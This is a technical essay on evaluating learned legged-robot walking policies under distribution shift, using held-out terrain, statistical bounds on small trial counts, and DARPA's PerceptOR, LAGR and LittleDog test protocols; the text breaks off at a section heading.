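# Held-out terrain tests in legged robot learning, and what they offer for testing AI policies under distribution shift

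## Learned walking policies, distribution shift and held-out tests

In a held-out terrain test, a legged robot crosses ground that its developers kept out of training and tuning, so that they can estimate how it will walk in places it has never been. Roboticists have long relied on such tests because natural and built ground varies too much for any training program to cover. Other trained AI systems will also eventually run under conditions their training left out, and someone has to judge beforehand how they will do. Legged robots are a good starting point for studying this problem because researchers can measure steps directly and falls are hard to misread.

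### What a walking policy does

Terrain tests evaluate a robot's policy, the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. A walking policy gets most of its observations from the robot's own body. Encoders measure the joint angles, and an inertial sensor measures how the trunk turns and accelerates. Some policies also take in the shape of the ground ahead from cameras or laser scanners, often as a grid of heights. (Roboticists call a policy without such terrain sensing "blind", a usage unrelated to blind tests.) An operator or a navigation program adds a command, typically a speed and a direction. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, note that developers almost always include a short history of these readings, since a single reading rarely reveals how the foot is interacting with the ground or how late the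 motors are responding.

The usual output is a target angle for each joint. A motor controller converts the target into a torque τ by the rule

τ = k_p (a − θ) − k_d θ̇

where a is the target angle, θ the measured angle, θ̇ the speed at which the joint is turning, and k_p and k_d are gains. The rule works like a damped spring: the further the joint is from its target, the harder the motor pulls, and during walking the joint never actually arrives. A policy of this kind can update its targets 50 times a second while the controller adjusts the torque 1,000 times a second. The networks are small. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, put them below 10 million parameters, against billions for vision and language models.

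### Learning on the robot and learning in simulation

Developers train most of these policies by reinforcement learning. The policy tries movements, a reward function scores them (adding points for holding the commanded speed and deducting points for jerky joint motion), and an algorithm adjusts the network to make higher-scoring movements more likely.

The trial and error can happen on the robot itself. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a four-legged robot learned to walk in two hours without simulation. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reduced the time to 20 minutes in several real-world settings. This kind of training doesn't need a model of the world, which could be wrong. But the robot falls, and someone or something has to put it back on its feet each time. Its experience is also limited to a few places on a few days.

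Simulation supplies far more of it. *SleepWalking* (2026), a paper on a robot that walks without terrain sensors, simulates 4,096 robots in parallel, two thirds of them on stairs and the rest on rough ground and slopes. Each of the 6,000 training rounds collects 98,304 control steps of a fiftieth of a second. The total is roughly 3,300 hours of walking, all simulated on one workstation.

Training in simulation leaves a mismatch between the simulator and the machine, which roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Real motors behave differently as they heat up, signals arrive with irregular delays, and soft feet deform where most simulators have rigid ones. Ha and colleagues add that a policy can come to depend on a feature of the simulator that doesn't exist in reality, and then fail as soon as it runs on hardware. The common remedy is domain randomization, which varies a simulator's physics,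 terrain and sensor errors during training in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range the policy has learned to tolerate. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), where a robot arm learned to push a puck, the simulator varied 95 parameters and drew new values for most of them at the start of each attempt. *OmniH2O* (2024) lists wide ranges for a humanoid robot, with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.1, masses of body parts from 70% to 130% of their nominal values, control delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, and a push every five seconds.

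Randomization produces a gait that Frey and colleagues call an average solution, not fitted to any particular robot or place. It was also not enough at first on legged hardware. Tan and colleagues, who in 2018 were among the first to try it on a walking robot, had to improve the simulator's model of the motors before transfer worked, and then randomized only the remaining uncertainty. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) treats this episode as the standard example of the method's limit.

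The ranges also matter to anyone designing a test, because they are part of what the policy has trained on. A floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3 lies well inside the range in *OmniH2O*, though it may look slippery to a spectator.

### Conditions, distribution shift and the generalization gap

Some notation makes tests easier to compare. Let c stand for a condition: everything that stays fixed during one run, including the terrain, the friction, the robot's body and its sensors. Let J(π, c) be the average performance of policy π under condition c, for instance its chance of reaching the far side without a fall. Training draws conditions from a distribution P. The test, or later the deployment, draws them from a distribution Q. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ, so that the policy meets conditions in different proportions from those in training, or meets conditions that training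 never contained. The generalization gap is

E_P[J(π, c)] − E_Q[J(π, c)]

or average performance under training conditions minus average performance under test conditions. A policy that completes 95% of its runs under P and 80% under Q has a gap of 15 points.

These definitions agree with those in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which calls c a "context". Zero-shot means that the policy runs under new conditions without any further training on them. Kirk and colleagues advise looking first at test performance and using the gap as a supplement. A policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is zero, and the gap can also be affected by test conditions that are easier or harder than the training ones. A walker that completes 60% of its runs under P and 58% under Q has a far smaller gap than the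 walker in the example above, but it is the worse walker.

Walking robots bring two further complications. First, J has to be the same measure under P and Q. A training reward that penalizes jerky joint movements is not comparable with a count of falls on a hillside. Second, when P is simulated and Q is real, the gap combines the effects of new terrain and of leaving the simulator. Separating them requires a third measurement, on real ground of a kind included in the simulation.

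In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) divide each step of a system's interaction with the world into five parts (the starting state, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy, the dynamics and the reward) and ask which part changed and when. For example, ice changes the dynamics, and a fogged camera changes the observations. Timing matters for robots because a motor can die halfway up a slope. Kirk and colleagues' definitions exclude that case because they hold the context constant within a run. Wibowo and colleagues count it as a change during operation, distinct from a change between training and deployment. They also hold that evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to untested kinds. None of the published experiments they selected for comparison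 included a change in the observation mechanism.

### Four degrees of novelty

Test conditions can lie nearer to the training conditions or further from them. A terrain class is a family of similar obstacles, such as steps, gaps or rocks, within which individual terrains vary. The training mix in *SleepWalking* had stairs with steps up to 0.25 meters high, slopes, and rough ground. For a policy with that training, the four degrees of novelty would look like this:

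- A new instance of a known class: a staircase with 0.17-meter steps that the simulator never happened to generate.
- A known class beyond its trained range: a staircase with 0.30-meter steps.
- A new class: a row of stepping stones with gaps between them.
- A changed body or sensor: the familiar stairs, but with a dead knee motor or an encoder that reads five degrees off. Roboticists who test damaged machines define such failures in advance as fault conditions.

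The first degree involves no distribution shift if the new staircase comes from the same generator with the same settings. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires at minimum that the test conditions not be among the training conditions, though their ranges may overlap. Performance inside the trained range is interpolation. Kirk and colleagues regard a test on held-out instances from the full training range as weak evidence, because it shows little more than that the policy has not memorized its training levels.

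Testing a policy outside its training range requires extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues describe a case between this and testing within the range, which their survey calls combinatorial interpolation. The policy has encountered each condition in training but not the combination. For example, training might include icy slopes and dry stairs but never icy stairs. A real test site can easily produce such combinations without anyone planning them.

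When a policy trained on stairs is tested on a new class of terrain, such as stepping stones, there is no way to measure how far the new terrain is from the old. The boundary between classes is therefore partly a matter of judgment, and a developer can draw it in a convenient place. Readers need the full list of training terrains more than the label "unseen".

The four degrees are ordered by novelty, and more novel terrain may be easier. A 0.26-meter step is formally beyond the trained range but hardly harder than a 0.25-meter one. A field of low rocks, though new to the policy, may be easier than the tallest stairs it trained on. Performance can also drop when nothing is new. A test that uses only 0.25-meter steps stays within the trained range, but its average score can be lower than the training average, which included many low steps.

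### Novelty and secrecy

A terrain can be new to the policy even if the developers have already seen it. Developers may build a stepping-stone course, keep it out of training, and test every version of the policy on it. They then keep the version that did best, and perhaps change the reward after watching the robot fall, so information about the course reaches the final policy through their choices.

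The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists repeated selection on test data as a source of bias, and a small calculation shows how large the bias can be. If a developer tests 20 versions of a policy for ten runs each, and every version would complete half of its runs in the long term, the chance that the best one completes at least eight is about two in three. The developer could then publish a score of 80% or more for a policy with a long-term success rate of 50%, and the difference would be due to luck.

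A blind test is one whose content the developers do not see before their system runs on it, as with the hidden terrain boards that DARPA, the US defense research agency, used in its LittleDog program. Blindness prevents developers from tuning their system to the test, but it does not make the test hard or new to the policy. An outside examiner could hide a course until the day of the test, and the course could turn out to be ordinary stairs, well within the trained range. The protection against tuning also weakens once the developers have seen their scores and can try again on the same course.

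### What a few successful runs can support

Runs on real robots are slow and expensive, so evaluations tend to include few of them. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that robotics researchers commonly evaluate a policy on fewer than 50 runs.

If a robot's true success rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all n runs is pⁿ. When it does succeed in all n, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since any lower value would make a perfect record less than 5% likely. Solving pⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/n).

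| Runs, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Three clean runs are therefore compatible with a robot that fails six times in ten. A single failure in ten runs lowers the bound from 74% to 61%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way for a success rate near 50% with ten trials per task. *Physical AI* calculates that a researcher needs about 356 independent trials of each policy to tell one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time.

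The formula assumes that runs are independent and that conditions do not drift between them. Vincent and colleagues say this assumption fails when testers continue until they have enough successes, or test while the light changes toward sunset. They recommend writing down, before the first run, the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, nothing is reset between jobs, so each job starts from whatever state the previous one left behind. Counting the jobs as separate observations would make the result look more certain than it is. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends counting whole runs instead, or allowing for the dependence in the analysis.

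For held-out terrain, the relevant sample size is usually the number of terrains. *Physical AI* states the rule as "repetition should match the claim". Ten runs over one rock pile are a fair sample of what the robot does on that rock pile, but for a claim about other rock piles they are a sample of one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) confirms that repeated trials in identical environments count as independent, but the distribution they come from contains only one environment.

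A little algebra shows why extra runs do not help. Take k terrains drawn at random, with m runs on each. Write B for the variance of the true success rate from one terrain to another, and W for the average variance of outcomes on a single terrain. The variance of the overall average is then

B/k + W/(km)

More runs per terrain shrink only the second term. If the robot always fails on some rock piles and never fails on the others, W is zero and extra runs add nothing.

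If a robot succeeds in all ten runs on each of ten terrains, its 100 successes give a lower bound of 97% on its success rate on those terrains. For further terrains from the same source, the sample size is only the 10 terrains, and the lower bound is 74% on the share of terrains where the robot would complete ten runs out of ten. If all 100 successes were on a single terrain, the corresponding bound would be 5%.

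Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, built this way of counting into training. They treat each environment as one independent draw from an unknown distribution and derive a bound on average performance in new environments from the same distribution. For a small drone avoiding obstacles, training on 1,000 simulated environments guaranteed an average collision-free rate of at least 88.6%. The drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 hardware trials in unseen environments. Those trials alone would support a lower bound of only about 72%.

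The same counting applies to terrain classes. A team that leaves three classes out of training, and whose robot then crosses every example of all three, has a sample of three for any claim about new classes, however many examples it built. Even the 37% lower bound on the success rate that three successes give assumes that the classes were drawn at random from a defined list. When developers pick the classes by hand, there is no such list, so the bound doesn't describe any population.

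## DARPA's blind and changing courses for off-road vehicles

DARPA developed much of its protocol for the LittleDog tests in two wheeled-vehicle programs, PerceptOR and LAGR. In both, a robot received a goal's coordinates and had to find its own way there across rough country. *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007) describes the practice the agency wanted to replace. Testing often meant one large demonstration at the end of a program, at worst under conditions the organizers had picked to make success likely. Each team also had its own vehicle, which made it extremely difficult to compare results between teams.

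### PerceptOR

PerceptOR, short for Perception for Off-Road Robotics, ran for three years in the early 2000s. Krotkov, Fish and colleagues (2007), in *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments*, name three distinctive features of its tests:

- A group independent of the developers conducted the experiments.
- Nobody rehearsed the runs, and teams had little advance knowledge of the courses.
- The vehicles' operators could not see a course until testing had ended.

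Independent testers have less reason to pick easy ground, and a team that cannot rehearse on a course cannot fit its software to the obstacles there. PerceptOR's tests were blind for the operators as well as the developers because the vehicles still needed human help. An operator who had walked the course could steer around a hole before the vehicle's sensors detected it, and the run would then look like a success for the software.

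The program held six experiments with 296 runs, which covered 130 km in 110 hours, an average of about 440 meters and 22 minutes per run. Over the program, emergency stops per kilometer fell by a factor of 22. Uplink data per kilometer fell by a factor of 46, which suggests that operators sent the vehicles far fewer commands. By the end of the third phase, the most reliable system typically drove through desert at 66 cm per second, about half walking pace, and covered 90% of the distance autonomously.

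The testers needed several measures because a team can improve any single one at the expense of the others. For example, a team can make emergency stops rare by driving very slowly, or reach high speeds by having the operator take over often. In *Toward Reliable Off Road Autonomous Vehicles Operating in Challenging Environments*, Kelly, Stentz and colleagues (2006), who built Carnegie Mellon University's entry, list autonomy level, waypoints reached, failure rate, speed and communications bandwidth as measures.

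It's hard to say how much of the 22-fold reduction came from better software. An emergency stop is partly a human judgment, so the rate can also fall as people come to trust the machine. It can also fall because later courses are easier, since the number of stops per kilometer isn't adjusted for difficulty. The desert figures also come from favorable ground. Away from open terrain and dirt roads, PerceptOR vehicles needed repeated help, and they drove into natural dead ends because their sensors had a short range.

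### LAGR's monthly tests

LAGR (Learning Applied to Ground Robots) ran from 2004 to 2008. DARPA kept the independent testers and the unfamiliar courses, and gave every team the same model of robot. The National Robotics Engineering Center at Carnegie Mellon designed and built 12 of them in seven months. At the kick-off meeting, teams had four hours of training and could program basic obstacle avoidance the same day.

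Each of the eight teams received two vehicles. Each vehicle weighed about 100 kg, steered with two driven front wheels, and had two pairs of stereo cameras, a GPS receiver, an inertial sensor and a bumper. It came with working navigation software, called the baseline code, which was inherited from PerceptOR and was state of the art in 2004. The code was modular, so a team could replace only the obstacle detector, for instance, and see whether the robot drove any better.

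After three months of familiarization, the teams began submitting code for monthly tests at a government site. The testers loaded each submission onto their own vehicle, which was identical to the teams' vehicles, and sent it from a starting point to a goal. Courses were typically about 100 meters long, and *Learning in a Hierarchical Control System* (Albus, Bostelman and colleagues) gives a usual mission time of less than four minutes. DARPA changed the course every month so that no team could memorize it. About 70% of the tests took place at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, and the rest in Hanover, New Hampshire, and San Antonio, Texas.

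After each test, the teams received complete logs, which they could use to recreate the conditions and work out what had gone wrong. The old course could then no longer serve as a blind test, but the next month's course was going to be different anyway. Sending code cost much less than bringing people and machines to a central site, so DARPA could afford to test this often. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took part in the program outside the competition, and its *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)* reports 27 tests in total. Some teams found that the monthly tests distracted them from longer-term work.

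Each course was secret, but the same government team designed test after test, mostly at one army base, so participants could learn what the base's vegetation looked like and which traps the testers favored. In terms of the four degrees of novelty, many of the later courses were probably new instances of a known class. The testers sometimes went further. Albus and colleagues mention challenges that required the vehicle to follow a path, to avoid dead ends by recognizing distant obstacles, and to drive without stereo vision, which changes the sensors rather than the terrain.

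DARPA also adjusted the difficulty to the teams' current abilities. This made the tests more useful for development, because developers learn little from a course that everyone or no one can finish. But it also made the courses a non-random sample of off-road terrain, so average scores on them do not generalize to other sites.

### Three runs on the same course

Each vehicle drove the course three times, and its software could keep what it learned from each run. According to *The LAGR Project*, the testers expected learning to improve performance from run to run. Only the first run was zero-shot. The later runs tested how well a system used its experience of a place, which is a different ability and should be scored separately.

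The team from NYU (New York University) and the company Net-Scale Technologies published its times for the three runs of Test 11, in February 2006: 5:10, 2:55 and 2:29. The team's notes indicate that the last improvement did not come from remembering the course. On the first run, the robot took an apparent shortcut into a dead end, and the motors' circuit breakers tripped and had to be reset. On the second, it remembered the map and took a better path, though it lost some time when it mistook wheel slip for collisions. Before the third run, the software erased the map because the GPS position had drifted too far. The robot drove into the same dead end again but got out quickly, and finished with the fastest run by any team in the test.

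So memory may explain the improvement from the first run to the second, but it cannot explain the one from the second to the third. The same system's slowest run on the course also took 2.1 times as long as its fastest, and a score based on the best run would differ greatly from one based on the first.

### Baseline-normalized speed

A new course every month created a problem of measurement. If a team's vehicle was slower in April than in March, either its software had got worse or the April course was harder. DARPA separated the two by running the baseline code on every course. The baseline-normalized score is

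team's speed on the course / baseline code's speed on the same course

and a score of 1 means that the team's software did no better than the code that came with the robot. Suppose one team has these results:

| Course | Baseline speed | Team's speed | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, open meadow | 0.8 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.25 |
| April, dense brush | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2.5 |

The team drove twice as fast in March as in April, but its normalized speed was twice as high in April, because the brush slowed the baseline code to a quarter of its March speed and the team's software only to half. Normalization matters for comparing results between courses, and therefore for measuring progress. It doesn't change the ranking within a month, because every team's speed is divided by the same number.

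The correction is exact only if difficulty affects all systems in the same proportion. Write the speed of system i on course c as

v_i(c) = s_i × e(c)

where s_i is the skill of the system and e(c) is the easiness of the course. Dividing by the baseline's speed cancels e(c) and leaves a ratio of skills that is the same on every course. But if a course contains something that stops the baseline and hardly affects another system, the easiness no longer cancels.

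The score depends, for example, on how many dead ends the testers build. Suppose that a team's software and the baseline both need 200 seconds for a course, so the team scores 1. The testers then add a dead end that delays the baseline by 200 seconds, while the team's software detects it from far away and loses no time. The team now scores 2, and another such dead end would raise its score to 3, although it drives no faster than before. If its software detected dead ends as late as the baseline does, it would lose the same time and still score 1.

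This is close to what happened in LAGR. Stereo vision on these robots became inaccurate beyond 7 to 10 meters, and vehicles that relied on it tended to drive into dead ends. Scientific American's *No Directions Required* describes a course from the last test, in San Antonio, where the goal lay directly behind a dead end made of plastic barriers 1.2 meters high. Many teams' robots could not see far enough to avoid it and usually needed two runs to map the whole barrier. The baseline was a fair comparison for those teams because it had the same weakness, but a team with good long-range vision would have scored unusually high on the same course.

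The ratio also seems to have changed with the ground. The NYU team reports that its early 2006 software drove 2 to 4 times as fast as the baseline on various courses. If comparing with the baseline had fully corrected for each course's difficulty, the ratio would have been the same on every course, apart from random variation between runs.

The vehicle's top speed also limits the score. The LAGR robot could drive at about 1.3 meters per second, so no software could score 3 on a course where the baseline averaged more than 0.43 meters per second. On easy ground, where the baseline is already fast, a nearly perfect system would get a mediocre score. If the baseline never reaches the goal, there is no meaningful speed to divide by.

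The type of average used to combine scores from several courses can change which system ranks higher. A system that scores 3.0 on one course and 1.0 on another has a mean of 2.0, and beats a system that scores 1.8 on both. With the geometric mean (here, the square root of the product of the two scores), the first system scores 1.73 and loses to the second, which still scores 1.8. The geometric mean has the advantage that the choice of baseline cannot affect the ranking, because the baseline's speeds cancel out. An ordinary mean gives extra weight to the courses where the baseline did badly.

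### Fixed thresholds and the results

To enter the second phase, a team had to drive at least 10% faster than the baseline on two of the last three tests of the first phase. Because the rule counted tests instead of averaging them, a team could not qualify because of one unusual course. All eight teams passed, with speeds from 1.2 to 2.2 times the baseline.

A 10% margin is small next to the variation in NYU's three runs. Suppose that a system no better than the baseline had a 30% chance of reaching 1.1 on any one test by luck. Its chance of doing so on at least two of three tests would be

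3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

or more than one in five. A pass was therefore weak evidence about a team near the threshold. That all eight passed is much better evidence of general progress, though not as strong as eight separate experiments would be. The teams shared a baseline measurement on each course, and if the baseline had a bad day, every score went up.

Jackel and colleagues explain that DARPA deliberately kept its performance requirements low so that teams could try risky approaches that might not be ready in time. NYU's later work shows why this was sensible. Its first system drove about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline and used no learning beyond remembering the map between runs. The next version, from the summer of 2006, learned to recognize distant obstacles while driving. It recognized them very well, but so slowly that the robot could hit a nearby obstacle before reacting.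 A third version fixed this by adding a fast, short-range obstacle detector. If DARPA had demanded higher speed every month, it would have favored the first system, which lacked the kind of learning LAGR was meant to promote.

For the second phase, DARPA set a goal of three times the baseline speed under more robust conditions. After the last test, Yann LeCun, who led the NYU team, told Scientific American that the best systems ran 2.5 times faster than the baseline, which would fall short of the goal. But at least one later summary credits the program with a threefold gain. *Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal* (Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues, 2009) reports that the system from the research institute SRI outperformed all nine other teams in the final blind tests on unseen terrain.

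LeCun's figure is no higher than the one NYU gave for its own software in early 2006, but the software may still have improved over those two years. The testers had been making the courses harder for the current systems, and not every new challenge would have slowed the baseline in the same proportion. To measure progress between the two dates, DARPA would have had to run the 2006 software on the 2008 courses, alongside the baseline.

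LeCun also worried that DARPA might not pay for further research of this kind, but the agency returned to repeated field testing in a later off-road program, RACER. DARPA (2024) lists RACER experiments about every six months, including some at Fort Irwin and Camp Roberts in California.

### Why teams shared code

DARPA fixed its thresholds in advance, so all of the teams could advance to the second phase, or none. In an elimination contest with a limited number of places, a team that gives a rival a good obstacle detector reduces its own chance of advancing. Under a fixed threshold, sharing the detector does not reduce that chance, and the team may get a better route planner in return. The teams still had a reason to compete, because DARPA told everyone the results of each test.

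Jackel and colleagues say that teams were more willing to share methods and even code because none would be eliminated. In the second phase, DARPA suggested that every team give NIST its best or most promising algorithms. NIST wrote a common interface to combine them in a single controller, and entered versions of this "best-of" system in eight of the last nine tests. The effect of the thresholds alone remains uncertain, because DARPA had asked for the sharing and there was no comparable program with elimination. Still, teams have an obvious reason to share when a rival's success can't eliminate them. DARPA also used fixed criteria for LittleDog, until a planned cut from six teams to three for the final phase.

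When several teams share an obstacle detector, their scores become harder to interpret. Their successes are no longer independent evidence that different approaches work, and terrain on which the detector fails can make all of them fail on the same day.

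## The LittleDog program and its hidden terrain boards

DARPA's Learning Locomotion program applied LAGR's common hardware and monthly tests to legged robots, which can fall over. The program ran from 2005 to 2009, according to Neuhaus, Pratt and Johnson's *Demonstration of quadrupedal locomotion over rough terrain using the littledog robot* (2010). Its robot, LittleDog, was a four-legged machine of about 3 kg that had to cross boards with rocks, logs, steps, barriers or gaps. Six teams wrote software for it, according to Scientific American's *DARPA Pushes Machine Learning with Legged LittleDog Robot*: Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford, the University of Southern California (USC) and the University of Pennsylvania.

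### A robot with a complete map

Boston Dynamics built the robots. Each leg had three motors, which *The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010) describes as too weak for a true jump. The robot was also too small to carry much computing power, so a workstation did most of the calculation and sent it commands by radio 100 times a second.

DARPA removed perception from the problem so that teams could concentrate on walking. A motion-capture system tracked reflective markers on the robot and the boards, and laser scans recorded the shape of each board. *Fast, Robust Quadruped Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, the USC team's paper by Kalakrishnan, Buchli and colleagues, gives the resolution of the scans as 1 mm. The software therefore always had the robot's position and a nearly perfect map of the ground.

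DARPA hid the test boards from the developers, but their software had a full map of the board before the robot started. Stanford's route planner spent about five seconds before each run using the map to work out the best direction of travel from every point on the board, so the robot could pick up a new route at once if it slipped. A good result on an unseen board is therefore evidence about planning footsteps and carrying them out, not about recognizing rocks through a camera. Outside the official tests, Kolter and Ng also tried the robot with only an onboard stereo camera, and it crossed one of the more difficult boards.

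The accurate map also made secrecy more important. A rigid board stays the same between runs, so a team that owned it could find a good sequence of footholds once and have the robot repeat it, with small corrections from motion capture. Such a script would soon fail outdoors, where brush bends and the light changes.

### Two ways of hiding the boards

Jackel and colleagues describe the procedure as it stood in 2007. DARPA first used each new board in a test, then gave it to the teams to practice on in their own laboratories. The boards were expensive, so the testers could not always bring a new one. When they reused a board, they usually tilted it or ran the course across it in another direction, so that a memorized run would fail.

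A turned or tilted board is a weaker test than a new one because the rocks are the same, so software that has learned which rocks offer good footholds can still apply what it learned. Turning the board does change the order in which the robot reaches the obstacles, and it can make a step up into a step down. Tilting the board can make a flat foothold slope.

Kolter and Ng describe a different arrangement for the final tests of the second and third phases. Throughout each phase, the teams had seven "A" boards for practice. The final test used separate "B" boards, which the teams did not have beforehand but which informally belonged to the same classes as the A boards. The teams could submit software for a very limited number of runs on the B boards before the final test, but they learned only how often the robot had crossed and how fast.

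With so little information, a team could not tell which rock had caused a fall or reconstruct the board, but it could compare two versions of its software and keep the one that did better. The official score came from new runs, so a lucky trial could not raise it. Choosing between versions this way could still favor software that suited those particular boards, though limiting the number of trials kept this effect small.

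By contrast, teams received complete logs in the monthly tests, as in LAGR. DARPA kept separate boards for the final test, so it could give detailed feedback for most of the year and still test teams on unfamiliar terrain at the end.

The sources disagree about whether teams ever saw the boards DARPA tested them on. Jackel and colleagues write that teams received new boards after the test. Drew Bagnell of the CMU team told Scientific American that the tests used terrain "that we've never seen nor will ever see." Kalakrishnan and colleagues write that they were never shown the external testers' boards, while Kolter and Ng say only that the B boards were not available before the tests. These accounts may describe different tests. DARPA could have handed over boards from the monthly tests and kept the B boards, or changed its practice after 2007. All the accounts agree that developers did not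 have a new board before their software ran on it.

### The thresholds

DARPA set the requirements for all three phases in advance. Jackel and colleagues give those for the first phase in both centimeters and leg lengths. This implies a leg of 12 cm, so the requirements for the other two phases can also be converted to leg lengths.

| Phase | Duration | Required speed | Obstacle height |
|---|---|---|---|
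| I | 15 months | 1.2 cm/s (0.1 leg lengths per second) | 4.8 cm (0.4 leg lengths) |
| II | 12 months | 4.2 cm/s (0.35) | 7.8 cm (0.65) |
| III | 12 months | 7.2 cm/s (0.6) | 10.8 cm (0.9) |

Scaled to a person with legs 90 cm long, the Phase III obstacles would be 81 cm high. The required speed rose sixfold over the program. To cover 1.2 meters, the distance over which the MIT team measured its speeds, the robot could take 100 seconds in Phase I but only 17 in Phase III.

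A speed threshold limits how carefully a robot can walk. The safest gait for LittleDog moves one leg at a time and keeps the center of gravity above the triangle formed by the other three feet. Stanford used only this gait in Phase II. For Phase III, the team added a trot and special maneuvers for particular obstacles, such as a jump with the front legs that the team trained by trial and error on the robot.

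It's unclear how many teams took part in the last phase. Jackel and colleagues announced a cut from six teams to three. Kolter and Ng count six teams in the first two phases and five in the last. Kalakrishnan and colleagues call their system the final submission to a program "in which five other teams also took part", which makes six, though they may mean the whole program. If Kolter and Ng are right, DARPA kept more teams than it had announced.

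### Stanford's results

Kolter and Ng publish their official results for each board, with speeds averaged over the best two of three runs. In Phase II, the robot passed at least two of the three runs on every board, and Stanford did not learn whether it passed the third.

| Board | Phase II speed (cm/s) | Phase III speed (cm/s) | Phase III crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 5.9 | 13.1 | 3 of 3 |
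| Barrier | 5.9 | 13.2 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular rocks | 7.4 | 11.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Steps | 5.4 | 6.2 | 3 of 3 |
| Logs | 7.2 | 4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Rocks | 5.6 | – | – |
| Slope | 6.5 | – | – |
| Sloped rocks | – | 5.7 | 3 of 3 |
| Side slope (optional) | – | 23.7 | 2 of 3 |
| V-ditch (optional) | – | 16.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Scaled steps (optional) | – | 6.6 | 2 of 3 |

All seven Phase II speeds exceed the 4.2 cm/s threshold, the slowest (on the steps) by 29%. In Phase III the robot completed all 18 runs on the six standard boards, but it was slower than the required 7.2 cm/s on the steps, the sloped rocks and the logs. Stanford had the highest average speed of the six teams in Phase II and the second highest in Phase III, when other teams exceeded the required speed on more boards.

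Averaging conceals those three slow boards. Kolter and Ng print a Phase III average of 9.7 cm/s. The six standard speeds in their table actually average 9.05. (A seventh board with a speed of about 13.6 cm/s would explain the difference, and the paper does mention seven practice boards, but the table has only six standard ones.) Either figure is comfortably above the threshold because fast crossings of the gap and the barrier make up for slow ones elsewhere. If the boards are equally long and the robot crosses them one after another, its speed over the whole distance is

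6 / (1/13.1 + 1/13.2 + 1/5.7 + 1/11.3 + 1/4.8 + 1/6.2) ≈ 7.6 cm/s

which is barely above the requirement. This average counts the slow boards for more because the robot spends more time on them. Someone who needs a robot to cross every kind of ground at a minimum speed should look at the individual boards, half of which fell short.

Taking the best two of three runs also removes failures from the speeds. The robot failed one run on the side slope, yet that board has the highest speed in the table. Counting failed runs as zero would lower the side slope speed from 23.7 to 15.8 cm/s and the scaled steps speed from 6.6 to 4.4 cm/s.

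The faster gaits helped on the gap and the barrier, where Stanford's speed more than doubled between the phases even though the obstacles had become larger. On the logs, the team could not get a dynamic gait to work reliably and kept the slow walk, and its speed fell by a third.

### What the other teams reported

DARPA did not officially release detailed results for all the teams, so most of the public results come from the teams themselves, which measured different things.

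USC makes the strongest claim. Kalakrishnan and colleagues report that their robot crossed every hidden test scenario, citing final results that DARPA disclosed to them privately, and they call this a testament to "true generalization ability". Their speeds come from their own laboratory, where the robot crossed all classes of terrain at 7.2 to 13 cm/s. The hardest rocks there were 10 cm high, or 76% of the robot's usable leg length. *Learning, planning, and control for quadruped locomotion over challenging terrain* (Kalakrishnan, Buchli and colleagues, 2010), a longer account of the same system, gives obstacle sizes up to the full length of the leg. All of USC's laboratory speeds meet the Phase III requirement, unlike Stanford's official speeds on three boards. But USC measured its speeds on different boards, which its team knew well.

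The MIT figures also come from practice terrain. In *Reliable Dynamic Motions for a Stiff Quadruped*, Byl, Shkolnik and colleagues measured speeds from 5.6 cm/s on very rocky ground to 12.5 cm/s on flat ground. At top speed, the robot succeeded at least 95% of the time on gaps, barriers and modular boards. It succeeded about 70% of the time on a more extreme climb onto raised rocks. The team also plotted the robot's pitch in 40 consecutive trials of the lunge that lifts both front legs over an obstacle. Even if all 40 succeeded, they would support a lower bound of only 93% on the success rate for that one movement under repeated conditions.

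MIT's lunge crossed gaps and barriers more than twice as fast as a crawl, a gain similar to Stanford's official one on the same two classes. Byl writes in the acknowledgments of *Metastable Legged-Robot Locomotion* (2008) that the team's riskier decision to design more dynamic motions during Phase II "paid off" in meeting the program's requirements.

CMU and IHMC published less that is relevant to the hidden boards. CMU's project page, *Learning for Locomotion*, says the team developed "winning solutions" to the monthly government tests. In *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion*, Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues (2011) report that their system guided LittleDog over a variety of rough terrain. The IHMC paper by Neuhaus and colleagues describes each trial as an attempt to reach the goal as fast as possible, and the program as a competition for the fastest speeds. This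 suggests that teams still competed with each other, even though they could advance by meeting fixed thresholds without beating anyone. CMU's claim to have won monthly tests is compatible with Stanford having the highest average in Phase II, because the two refer to different events. Nobody outside the program can rank the teams without the full results.

### Which kind of novelty the boards tested

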